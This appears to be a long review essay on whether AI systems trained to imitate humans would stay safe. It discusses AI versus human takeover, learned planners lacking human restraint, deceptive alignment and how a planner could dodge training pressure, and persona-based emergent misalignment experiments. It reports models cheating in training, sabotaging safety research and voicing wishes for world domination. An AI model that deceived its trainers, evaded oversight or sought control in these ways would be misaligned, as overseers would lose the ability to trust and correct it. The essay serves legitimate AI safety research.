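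Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has raised a related concern about language models in public talks. People write and speak to achieve their goals, so a system that learns to produce the same words may acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. Some human goals, such as curing a disease, would be harmless or even welcome in a machine, but others, such as becoming president, would not.

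Michael Cohen co-wrote both Bengio's paper and the paper with Hutter that defends imitation. Their conclusions differ but don't flatly contradict each other, since a human-like system could cling to life and power without wanting humans to go extinct. Bengio's paper also deals largely with language models, which learn from millions of people and may copy any of them badly. An exact copy of one person would remove part of the worry, because it would have her affections and sense of guilt as well as her fear of death. People do sometimes give up power, or even their lives, for the sake of others. The argument shows that a good copy would have a motive for resisting control, but not how often that motive would outweigh the others.

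### Restraint that comes from outside

Human societies get by without trusting anyone's motives completely. Carlsmith points out that people have never shared a single set of values. They live together partly because checks and balances, and the limits of each person's power, keep them from having to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators of the universe. He says this makes AI safety look more like a problem of the balance of power than one of values.

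This reply is a weak defence of copying people, because a copy inherits the official's character but not the limits around her. The copy might keep expecting audits for some time, as she does, but someone would have to build the equivalents of her auditors and courts.

Those equivalents would have to be strong enough to matter. Bengio and his co-authors argue that agreements between rivals hold when neither side can be sure of winning. Two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but the peace is no longer stable if one finds a reliable way to win. Bengio and his co-authors also compare advanced AI to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same place in an ecosystem and does not need them to survive. Carlsmith adds that having many powerful AIs instead of one would not solve the problem by itself. The AIs might strike bargains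 among themselves and leave humans out, so whoever cares about human welfare needs enough power to defend it.

### A human ruler or an AI ruler

People who accept all this might still prefer a human template because they think the alternatives are worse. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) compares two disasters, one in which a person or small group uses AI to take over the world and one in which an AI takes over by itself. He offers his conclusion tentatively.

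Davidson first compares typical humans with typical AIs, before either has taken over. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the chatbots of early 2025 were patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to what each was rewarded for. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors, and selfishness still often helps people in ordinary life. Developers can watch an AI during training much more closely than society can watch a person, and can repeatedly reward it for good behaviour.

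But the people and AIs that seize power are not typical, so a typical human is the wrong comparison. Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves. As a made-up example, suppose the quality of human values averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI values are better on average, at 1, but we are much less sure about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If everything that scores below −1 seizes power, the AIs that do so are worse than the humans, averaging about −2.8 compared with about −1.5.

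Davidson qualifies this by arguing that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its ultimate aims are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI could learn fairly good aims without learning that respect, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also doubts that AIs would want anything very alien, because he expects them to form much the same high-level concepts as humans.

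The selection may be severe for humans. Davidson expects the sort of person who seizes control of the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy). People also act from sadism and revenge, which he thinks are less likely in an AI, and they are more prone than an AI to the huge blunders that a ruler of the world could make. But he also suggests that such people are often cruel because cruelty is useful to them, and that a ruler with total security and limitless wealth would have less use for it.

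Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he also lists considerations against this view. Training may increasingly take place in automated environments that reward finishing a task, which could produce drives such as making progress every minute or avoiding anything not strictly necessary. An AI with those drives might use the future for something of almost no value to humans.

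### Objections to Davidson's comparison

Many of the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* attack the premise that chatbots are nice. Some commenters argued that chatbots only act nicely. They said a sufficiently capable AI would behave well to get through training whatever it wanted, so its behaviour in training would not show whether its aims were good. Davidson had originally written that AIs were "only ever rewarded for being nice and helpful". In the May 2025 revision he changed "being" to "appearing", which makes the claim more accurate but weakens the inference from it. Another commenter cited experiments in which an early model, GPT-3.5, cooperated in about 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemma games, against 37 per cent for humans, but noted that the model had nothing to gain or lose.

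Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson's case for AI rulers was right if aligning AI turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. He thought it would be easy if developers kept to text prediction with a little training on human feedback. But he expected them to use much more reinforcement learning that rewards results, and companies' descriptions of their recent models support this. His objection weakens Davidson's case but does not apply to an exact copy of a human, which has had no such training. So the harder someone thinks it is to give an AI good aims through reward, the better a human template looks by comparison.

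Other commenters thought extinction much more likely under an AI than under a human ruler, for reasons close to those of Cohen, Hutter and Grilo: almost nobody wants it, and human rulers want other people around, if only as frightened subjects. Someone replied to one of these critics that nobody has ever had that much power, as Barnett had also argued, and that brutal conquerors still needed followers, whereas a ruler with advanced AI could replace them with artificial companions who were funnier, braver and more loyal. The critic doubted that most people would accept the substitutes. He also said that a tyranny with survivors, unlike extinction, leaves some chance of better times. The critics seem to be right on this point, at least about rulers who still want human company.

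An exact copy belongs in neither of Davidson's categories. The table compares all three cases on the considerations that he and his critics raise.

| | Human ruler with AI tools | AI ruler trained by reward | Exact copy of a human as ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Varied, but recognisably human | Perhaps kinder, much less certain | The same as the human's |
| Sadism and revenge | Possible | Less likely | Possible |
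| Disastrous blunders | More likely, unless the ruler takes AI advice | Less likely | The same as for the human |
| Wish for human company | Usually strong | Perhaps none | Usually strong at first |
| Ageing and death | Yes, unless technology prevents them | No | No |

A copy thus has a human's vices and an AI's lifespan. Its one advantage over a human usurper is that it need not have sought power. Davidson's pessimism about human rulers is based largely on the kind of person who fights to the top. The official's copy got control of the treasury because it was good at handling permits. Selecting for that skill doesn't favour the people most likely to abuse power, provided that they don't choose whom to copy.

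### One person or many

That proviso makes it important which person is copied. A developer who copies one individual can study her record, interview her friends and reject anyone cruel or vengeful. This would address much of what Davidson fears about humans. It would do little about Carlsmith's problem, because a kind and honest woman may still have an idea of the good life that millions of people would find unbearable. It would not solve Dai's problem either, because she earned her good record in conditions where her judgement works, and it may not predict how she would act in others.

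Language models roughly copy everybody at once, but they tend to play a particular character rather than an average person. Bengio and his co-authors explain that the text a model is given tends to evoke this persona, which need not be benevolent. Developers cannot foresee every context, so they cannot foresee every persona. Even if the model copied each person perfectly, its safety would depend on the worst character someone could evoke while it had real power.

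A developer could instead copy several carefully chosen people and require most of them to agree before the system did anything drastic. Suppose there are seven copies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of supporting a seizure of the state. The chance that at least four would support it is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one copy acting alone. Differences in values make any single ruler frightening, but they are useful here because members who want different futures have reason to block one another.

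But the calculation assumes that members fail independently, and most people share the failings that Dai and Bengio describe. An argument that could fool one member might well fool five. If the humans in charge proposed to shut down the whole council, all seven members would have the same reason to object.

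## The case that matching outputs can hide a different mind

Suppose the official is completely trustworthy and would certainly turn down control of the state. This is reassuring only if the AI would make the same choice, and its makers know only that it agrees with her about permits. Several writers have described how a system could match a person almost perfectly in training while using a very different process to produce its outputs.

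Cohen and Hutter try to rebut six arguments of this kind. Two come from Yudkowsky, and one each from Krueger, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the essayist Gwern Branwen and a group led by Evan Hubinger. Only the Hubinger group's argument comes from a research paper, and one of Yudkowsky's was a tweet, so Cohen and Hutter rewrote all six as numbered steps.

### A planner without the human limits

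Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should end up with something close to human planning. Saying that the official works out which option best serves her aims explains twenty years of permit decisions much more briefly than listing every file and its outcome. The trained network would then contain a learned planner, a part that selects actions by their expected consequences. But Krueger doesn't expect the learner to recover the official's way of planning exactly, and he thinks the differences could be dangerous.

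His example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or who values any outcome only up to a point. The official might want to clear the backlog by December without thinking about backlogs decades later. There might also be a limit to how much she values clearing a backlog, however many files are in it. An AI could learn to plan as she does but without these limits. It would then have a reason to prevent any future backlog, and control over the budget, the staff and the off switch would help it do so.

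Krueger did not claim to know how serious this was. He acknowledged that small errors of imitation might be harmless, and that developers might be able to choose kinds of model unlikely to learn to plan.

In a later discussion he said that his main concern was superhuman planning, because it may be simpler to describe than human planning. "Consider every action, predict its results and choose the best" takes one line. A description of how the official plans would have to add that she considers at most three options, is optimistic about deadlines and won't think about work after five o'clock. A learner biased towards short descriptions might leave out these details.

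Someone replied that the records would rule out such a planner immediately, because a superhuman planner would have taken over the world or done something equally drastic to achieve almost any goal, and the human had not. Krueger thought this was a very good argument. But he was picturing a neural network, which he thought might learn in leaps. It could learn planning as a general explanation first and add the human restrictions later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

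Training can add a restriction only where its effects appear in the records, so it may never add some restrictions. If it did eventually add them all, that period would matter only if someone used the network too early.

### Whether the records can separate the two planners

Cohen and Hutter call Krueger's worry the "simplicity of optimality" argument. They ask how an AI could be clever enough to take over the world but fail to notice that people don't plan optimally. If optimal planning includes taking over the world just to be sure, they say, no human has ever planned optimally in any context. An optimal planner of that kind is easy to distinguish even from people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper.

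This argument is convincing for a planner with superhuman skill, who would write more persuasive letters than the official and never add up a column wrongly. The official's records contain mistakes on nearly every page, and any learner capable enough to be dangerous would notice that each mistake is evidence against the hypothesis that she plans that well.

But a planner could have the official's skill, memory and bad habits, and differ from her only in lacking some restraint. It would predict exactly what she did in every case where the restraint made no difference. Both explanations have the same log-loss on those cases, so more records of the same kind will not separate them. The absence of a takeover from the records doesn't help either because, as in Barnett's objection, she never had the option.

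Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which two explanations differ by a small edit. They argue that an advanced algorithm will make the edit if doing so explains the data better. That argument doesn't apply when the two explanations agree on every case in the data. They also object that it would be cumbersome for a model to act like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few. But this rival uses the same planner everywhere, with one clause missing, so it may be the shorter of the two descriptions.

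Much therefore depends on which human limits show up in ordinary life.

| Human limit | How it appears in ordinary records | Would the records expose a planner without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited skill | Mistakes in almost any long document | Yes |
| Little concern for the distant future | Late savings, missed check-ups | Mostly |
| Aims that a moderate success satisfies | People who stop once they have enough, at everyday stakes | Only at those stakes |
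| Unwillingness to take total control | Opinions, but no actual choices | No |

Krueger's example of a limited horizon is one of the easier differences to detect, because short-sightedness affects so many everyday decisions. The difference in the last row is harder to detect. A language model is trained to predict what people say they would do with absolute power. It could do this well and still have learned an account of how people act that leaves out the restraint, because predicting what people say about power is different from predicting what they do with it.

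Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore works against the superhuman planner, but not against the unrestrained one in situations where no record shows the restraint. Settling those situations would require a separate argument about inductive bias.

This kind of uncertainty also matters in a different design that Cohen and colleagues studied, in which a KL penalty is meant to keep a reinforcement learner close to a predictor of a trusted person. They found that the penalty does not reliably restrain an advanced learner. If the predictor has no data on the person in some strange situation, its predictions there are uncertain, so it assigns some probability to actions she would never take. The learner can seek out such situations and take those actions for only a small penalty.

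One remedy is for the imitator to ask the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues, working with Neel Nanda, designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and consults the demonstrator with the probability left over. Suppose one plausible hypothesis gives the official a 99 per cent chance of refusing the state and a 1 per cent chance of taking it, and another gives 5 and 95 per cent. If the imitator uses the lower figure for each action, it refuses 5 per cent of the time, takes the state 1 per cent of the time and asks her the other 94 per cent. Its questions become rare as it learns. This deals directly with the unrestrained planner, provided that the true explanation is among the hypotheses and the official is there to answer, but ordinary training on the log-loss does not include such questions.

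### Evidence from chess and from shopping

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a network that learned to copy a planner. The network proposes moves, and the planner, a search program, works through their consequences. During training, the network learns to match how much the search examined each move, using the same kind of loss as in behavioural cloning, with the search in place of the human expert. Earlier work found that the network learned to look ahead by itself. It represents later moves in a winning line, and those representations influence its choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to longer plans and alternative moves. So Krueger's first step, from copying a planner's choices to planning, is realistic in at least one case.

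Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found a way the copy differs from its teacher. They worked out which move the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the network's choice at some layer but not at the end, even though the look-ahead was working normally. The late layers shifted the choice towards safe moves, and most of the lost solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network against this shift, it recovered 71.7 per cent of them. The search itself would have put almost all its weight on the winning move.

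This result supports Krueger's second step, that the copy will be inexact, but the network is more cautious than the planner it copies, which is the opposite of the error he feared. The result also shows that a network can contain a working planner that does not control its output. A chess network copying a search program differs greatly from a language model copying people, so this is evidence that these things can happen, but not that they are typical.

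Researchers who experiment on language models mostly have to infer the process from the choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as jam, in 140,000 trials. In some trials the buyer was treating herself or browsing a specialist shop, and in others she was replacing something she had run out of. All 12 models chose the premium product more often in the indulgent contexts, as people do.

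According to one theory of human choice, an indulgent context makes people care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues tested for this pattern by varying price and quality separately in the ten models for which they could measure the strength of each preference. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and context showed both shifts, about the same as the quarter expected if each shift had gone in a random direction. Another 12 per cent showed the reverse of both, and the remaining 62 per cent showed one without the other.

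The models' choices looked human, but mostly they didn't seem to weigh price against quality as people do. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the theory being right about people. They tested models that developers had trained to follow instructions, so the mismatch may not come from imitation alone.

It is harder to say whether such differences lean towards the optimal planning Krueger worried about. Some results suggest they do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step maximise expected gains when they have no other instructions, and *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes its models as consistent and driven by outcomes. But reasoning models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so they are poor evidence about imitation.

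*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), however, found that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma departed from the game-theoretic solution in the same ways as people, but to a greater degree. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), reports that models discount future rewards more steeply than humans do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had dropped the limited human horizon.

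An apparent gain in rationality may only reflect a weaker reaction to new data. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) concludes that models standing in for people in business experiments were on average closer to the optimal decision than the people were. One forecasting task measured how strongly forecasters react to new data, with an ideal score of 0 in a stable environment and 0.94 in an unstable one. Humans scored 0.59 in the stable environment and 0.89 in the unstable one, while the four models scored between 0.15 and 0.40 in the first and between 0.26 and 0.71 in the second. The models reacted less than people did in both environments, which brought them closer to the ideal in the stable one and further from it in the unstable one. These experiments make it hard to believe that current models choose by the same process as humans, but they do not show a general shift towards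 optimal planning.

### Predicting people is harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) has a more general reason to expect a different kind of mind. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that people underestimate what training on text demands of a model. Someone can write the line "8633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two prime numbers and multiplying them. A model that has seen only "8633 =" has to find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, a model predicting a news article has to guess events that the reporter already knew about.

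The same asymmetry applies to mistakes. The official misremembers a regulation because her memory is imperfect. To predict that mistake, a model has to have learned enough about her to work out which regulation she will misremember and how, and it may also have learned the correct version. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being a human, and harder, so he would be surprised if language models ended up thinking as humans do.

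The mistakes in the official's records prove that she is not a superhuman planner, and a good learner will conclude that she isn't. But the learner could be far more skilled than she is and still reproduce her mistakes, because that is its task, so they prove nothing about the learner itself.

In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic called the comparison of difficulty a kind of category mistake. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense next. Perfectly predicting everything that reaches a person's eyes would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, since both would require understanding nearly everything. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks. He was answering people who thought that a system trained to imitate human text could have no reason to become smarter than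 the people who wrote it.

The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related objection. Predicting the next token describes how a model learns, just as predicting the next sensation partly describes how a brain learns. Neither fact implies that the resulting mind thinks only about prediction.

The critics have the stronger argument about minds. Yudkowsky's narrower claim holds, because a system that improved beyond human ability would still lower its log-loss. But the difficulty of a task does not determine how a system will attempt it or how well it will do. His argument does show that a system that writes as people write need not think as they do, since a good predictor could produce the same words in a different way.

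*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, makes a practical distinction between imitation and prediction. The paper gives no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. A predictor might exceed them by working out what a more capable human, whom it has never observed, would write. It would then be relying on an understanding of the world that goes beyond any one person's habits.

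### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky also compares a language model to an actress, who can play a character without sharing its traits. The current version is in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares’s 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a talented actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. Learning this would not make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because a drunk actress might confuse one drunk with another.

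They extend this to emotions and good character. People can predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little of the anger, which works because human brains are so alike. A network that starts with nothing like a human brain can't do this, so they expect it to predict anger in some other way. Likewise, if a company trained a model only on humanity's kindest words, its output might move readers to tears, but they think the model would still only be performing kindness.

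The worry about the permit AI is that it plays an honest official because the role calls for honesty, while whatever is playing the role has other aims. Its behaviour would match an honest official's for as long as the role covered the situation.

The weak point in the analogy is that the actress had a personality, a career and a private life before she walked into the bar. A network starts as random numbers, and every trait it has comes from training. Training on text may well produce a mechanism that can play many people, but the analogy doesn't support the further claim that this mechanism has aims of its own. It shows only that a performer need not have the character's traits. The argument therefore depends on the separate reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting strange drives in AI systems.

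On the other hand, the burden of proof they place on optimists is reasonable. Anyone who thinks the model's inner workings will resemble the role needs a reason beyond a convincing performance, such as evidence about how models learn linked traits from text.

### Planners inside the predictor

In a January 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky argued that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or planning, it must contain the ability to do mathematics and planning. Cohen and Hutter, who respond to the tweet, call this the rational subroutine argument and add a last step, in which the planning part works out that controlling people would best serve its goals and sets out to do so.

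The first reply is that the argument confuses two kinds of planning. To predict people, a system needs to simulate the slightly lazy planning that people do, not plan in a way that would use every resource in reach to make success more certain.

Their second reply is about how a planner connects to the world. A planner needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the AI is predicting how the official would order new computers. Its planner works out which emails she would send and what she would pay, then returns a list of keystrokes. No computers arrive, because nobody has sent the emails. To seize control by itself, the planner would have to be solving a different problem, namely which values to write into the memory of the machine it runs on, and predicting the official never requires solving that.

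This reply succeeds against the argument as stated. A system can be able to plan without wanting to rule, and the chess network shows that a planner's answer may not even reach the output. The actress analogy also counts against the alarming step. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a simulation does not usually leak out and turn the predictor into the thing it predicts. If simulating a drunk doesn't make the predictor drunk, simulating a planner doesn't obviously give it a planner's ambitions. One could answer that training would keep planning, because it improves predictions, but not drunkenness, because it makes them worse. That explains why the predictor would acquire the skill of planning, but not why it would acquire a goal that involves controlling people.

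The reply is less reassuring once someone connects the model to an email account. If the model acts in the official's place, other software sends the emails it writes, so its ordinary outputs carry out the planner's plan. That's harmless if the planner has all the official's limits, but if one is missing, the plan can do damage without any subroutine breaking out, and Krueger's question arises again.

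Yudkowsky's older version, from 2008, is the attention director argument. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, and a part of the system that makes such decisions has the goal of accuracy. More computing power would improve accuracy, and controlling humanity would provide more computing power.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this part of the system has no evidence that its decisions affect anything outside the current calculation. During training, a choice about what to think about changes the computation that produces a prediction, and has no other effect that the system observes. Two models fit this experience. In the simpler one, the choices affect only the calculation. In the other, they also affect Earth, through hardware faults or some other leak that the system has never observed. The second model also has to specify how they do so, and Cohen and Hutter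 think a learner would rarely give it much weight.

One objection is that the system already has a detailed model of Earth, including computers, because it needs one to predict people. One reply is that even if this model includes the computer the system runs on, it still doesn't show what would happen if the system chose differently. To compare options, a planner needs a model with a place to insert each possible choice, and adding that place makes the model more complex.

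This is a good reply for a system trained only on fixed text, and the goal of predicting one token well is in any case very short-term. But the reply does not carry over to an agent trained by reward on tasks with tools. Such an agent sees the effects of its actions during training, which gives the more complex model the evidence it lacked before.

### Mistaken beliefs about the source of the data

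Two of the six arguments concern what the imitator infers about the source of its data. In Christiano's, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian demon argument, an ideal predictor considers every possible explanation of its observations. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor somewhere is simulating them. They would broadcast accurate human behaviour until a well-chosen "mistake" could give them influence over our world. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would repeat the mistake.

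Past data cannot refute the explanation, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the trick. How likely it is therefore depends on how complicated it is. In the theory Christiano was using, each extra binary digit in an explanation's description halves the explanation's starting probability, so one that is 20 digits longer than its rival starts about a million times less likely.

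Cohen and Hutter argue that the explanation involving these beings will always be longer than a similar one without them. The beings would have to choose at random among worlds worth influencing and happen to pick ours. A predictor could instead suppose directly that its data come from a random world of that type. This explanation is shorter and gives the same predictions, except for the beings' trick.

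This seems right, though nobody can calculate the description lengths to check. The argument is also far from practice, because real networks do not consider every possible explanation. Christiano thought only that the scenario might be correct for the systems people will build.

Branwen's character destiny argument comes from a 2022 short story in which a model comes to believe that its recent outputs are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has no reason to prefer this idea to the truth, that ordinary people wrote its data, unless someone deliberately sets up that scenario. Even then, they argue in the passage that Barnett picked up, a human author's villain would not have a plan that worked.

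The first part of this answer is weaker now that companies routinely tell their models, at the start of a conversation, that they are AI systems, which makes text about AI characters relevant to what comes next. Whether the model then plays a villain depends on which personas its training makes likely. The second part still holds for pure imitation of human authors, but it relies on the model's limited ability, so it doesn't rule out smaller harms that a human author could plan, such as fraud or blackmail.

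### A goal that waits for deployment

The remaining argument is the only one in which the system behaves well in training on purpose. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes deceptive alignment, in which a learned planner with its own goal understands that it is in training. It knows that training will alter it if it behaves wrongly, so it behaves as its trainers want until deployment and pursues its own goal afterwards. In the permit AI, such a planner would work out what the official would do and output that for every training file, so its record would be as good as an honest imitator's.

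Cohen and Hutter first object that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, so anyone who uses them against imitators has to argue separately that they apply. Hubinger has said he thinks the point applies to any form of machine learning.

They also doubt that the planner would have the beliefs it needs. To wait for deployment, it must think of itself as something that persists after the current calculation and the next parameter update. Imitation training doesn't reward that belief, because it rewards only the accuracy of the present prediction, and a planner can work well without any view about what it is.

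This makes deception less likely to arise from imitation alone. But text from the internet describes how companies train and deploy language models, and a model that predicts such text well has learned those facts. It is unclear whether a planner inside the model would apply them to itself. The pressure to do so is much greater in post-training, where a model receives rewards for whole tasks.

Their second objection is that if the deceptive planner always approves the human-like answer during training, it contributes nothing that a constant "yes" would not. Training should therefore replace the planner with that constant, or reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions. They also argue that the planner could not protect itself, because a single choice between approving and not approving gives it no control over the many small adjustments that training makes.

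A toy model helps to test this. Let *h* be the probability that the human-like part of the network gives to the official's actual decision, and *b* the probability that the planner's preferred behaviour would give it. If the planner approves the human-like answer with weight *g*, the network's probability for the actual decision is

$$p = g\,h + (1-g)\,b$$

If *h* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the loss −ln *p* is about 0.69 when *g* is 0.5. Replacing the planner with a constant "yes" would lower the loss to about 0.105, so training strongly favours that change. When *g* is 0.999, the loss is already about 0.106, and removing the planner would lower it by less than 0.001. If the network computes *g* with the usual S-shaped function, which flattens out near 1, the gradient on the planner's parameters is also about 450 times smaller than it was at 0.5.

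So a planner can avoid most of the pressure by approving every time, without fine control over the adjustments. The formula also contains only training cases, so the loss doesn't change if the planner would withhold approval in a situation that training never includes. The toy model leaves out the other half of Cohen and Hutter's objection, that the planner occupies parameters that could be put to better use. That pressure is real, but its strength depends on how short of capacity the network is and whether the planner shares its parameters with the human-like part.

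Cohen and Hutter admit that sharing complicates matters and that theirs is "not a knockdown argument", but they think a version of it survives. They compare the case to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to identify artists. A planner's unused ability to defect might fade in the same way. But it might not if the planner constantly uses the same planning ability to predict how people plan, because training would then maintain most of the machinery and only the hidden goal would be idle.

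Their reply therefore shows that imitation creates no pressure for a network to develop a deceptive planner and some pressure for it to lose one. It does not show that training would remove a deceptive planner the network already had, for instance because developers had trained it by reward before returning to imitation. To be sure the planner was gone, a developer would have to look inside the network, because we are assuming that its outputs in training match the official's.

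## The case that learning from human text yields human-like generalisation

The permit records are not enough to determine what the AI would do with control of the state, so other evidence is needed. One possible source is the enormous amount of human writing that a language model learns from before it is trained on permits. In that writing, people's traits are correlated. For example, a character who checks every document and sends back gifts rarely joins a coup. If a model learns these correlations, it might act as that kind of person would, even in situations that its later training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare the model to an actress, ask optimists for roughly this sort of evidence.

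### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most detailed statement of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the idea to earlier writers. They wrote it for Anthropic and draw most of their examples from Claude, the assistant the company sells. They know the system better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in a theory that makes it look understandable. Several of their claims rest on their own experience with the models.

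Their account starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a story, for example, Linda might ask David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The same goes for a forum argument or a speech by Barack Obama. A model that predicts such texts well can therefore simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and AI systems such as the robots of science fiction.

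In post-training, developers write conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model until it produces the Assistant lines they want. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, for illustration, that the model initially assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the Assistant being an honest official and 0.1 per cent to its being a saboteur. Suppose also that an honest official approves a building with a hidden structural fault 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, and a saboteur does so half the time. If the developers add a training example in which the Assistant approves such a building, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, raises the probability of the saboteur to about 5 per cent. A second example raises it to 71 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent. The Assistant would then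 probably behave as a saboteur even in work unrelated to buildings.

A narrower explanation also fits, in which the official is honest about everything except hidden faults and approves half of the buildings that have them. But such people hardly ever appear in text. If this official starts with a probability of one in a million, she stays a thousand times less likely than the general saboteur however many examples the trainers add, because both explanations predict the examples equally well. This claim about inductive bias gives a reason, missing from Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, why a learner might prefer one of two explanations that fit the records equally well.

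The theory predicts that training the Assistant on a response will make it more like the sort of person who would respond that way. The context matters. If a user explicitly asks for insecure code, an honest programmer might supply it as readily as a malicious one, so supplying it is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code become malicious in general, but models trained on the same code with such a request added do not. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in the school play.

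Plain statements about the Assistant can also work as evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant's character can shift with the conversation so far, that some inputs make the model stop acting as the Assistant altogether, and that post-training can teach skills that no character in the text had. They also think the strictest version of the theory, in which post-training only changes how likely each character is, goes beyond the evidence.

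### Bad advice and bad character

The best-studied test of the theory is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

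Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set, then asked it 44 questions on other matters. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when the user needed money quickly.

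Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This is to be expected if the training changes the character, since absurd advice could come from a joker, but plausible bad advice suggests someone who wants to do harm. Models trained on the absurd advice did give more satirical answers.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than a written example. They therefore concluded that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

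Other groups have found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, according to the literature review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

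Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The feature that most influenced misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four models whose parameters are public. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

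The features seem to exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took patterns of internal activity associated with particular traits from early stages of pretraining and found that adding them to the finished assistant still strengthened those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports something similar for emotions, which its tests detected equally well in base models and in the assistants built from them.

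These experiments test generalisation, because the questions differ from the training examples in subject and kind. But the change in character is less uniform than the example of the made-up saboteur suggests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the change varied a good deal between test questions, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model respond more to personas overall but less to a particular attribute. A persona therefore seems to be a loose set of traits that don't all change together.

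More realistic training has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a stronger effect in Claude, which sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination after learning to cheat in training.

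### Ninety harmless facts

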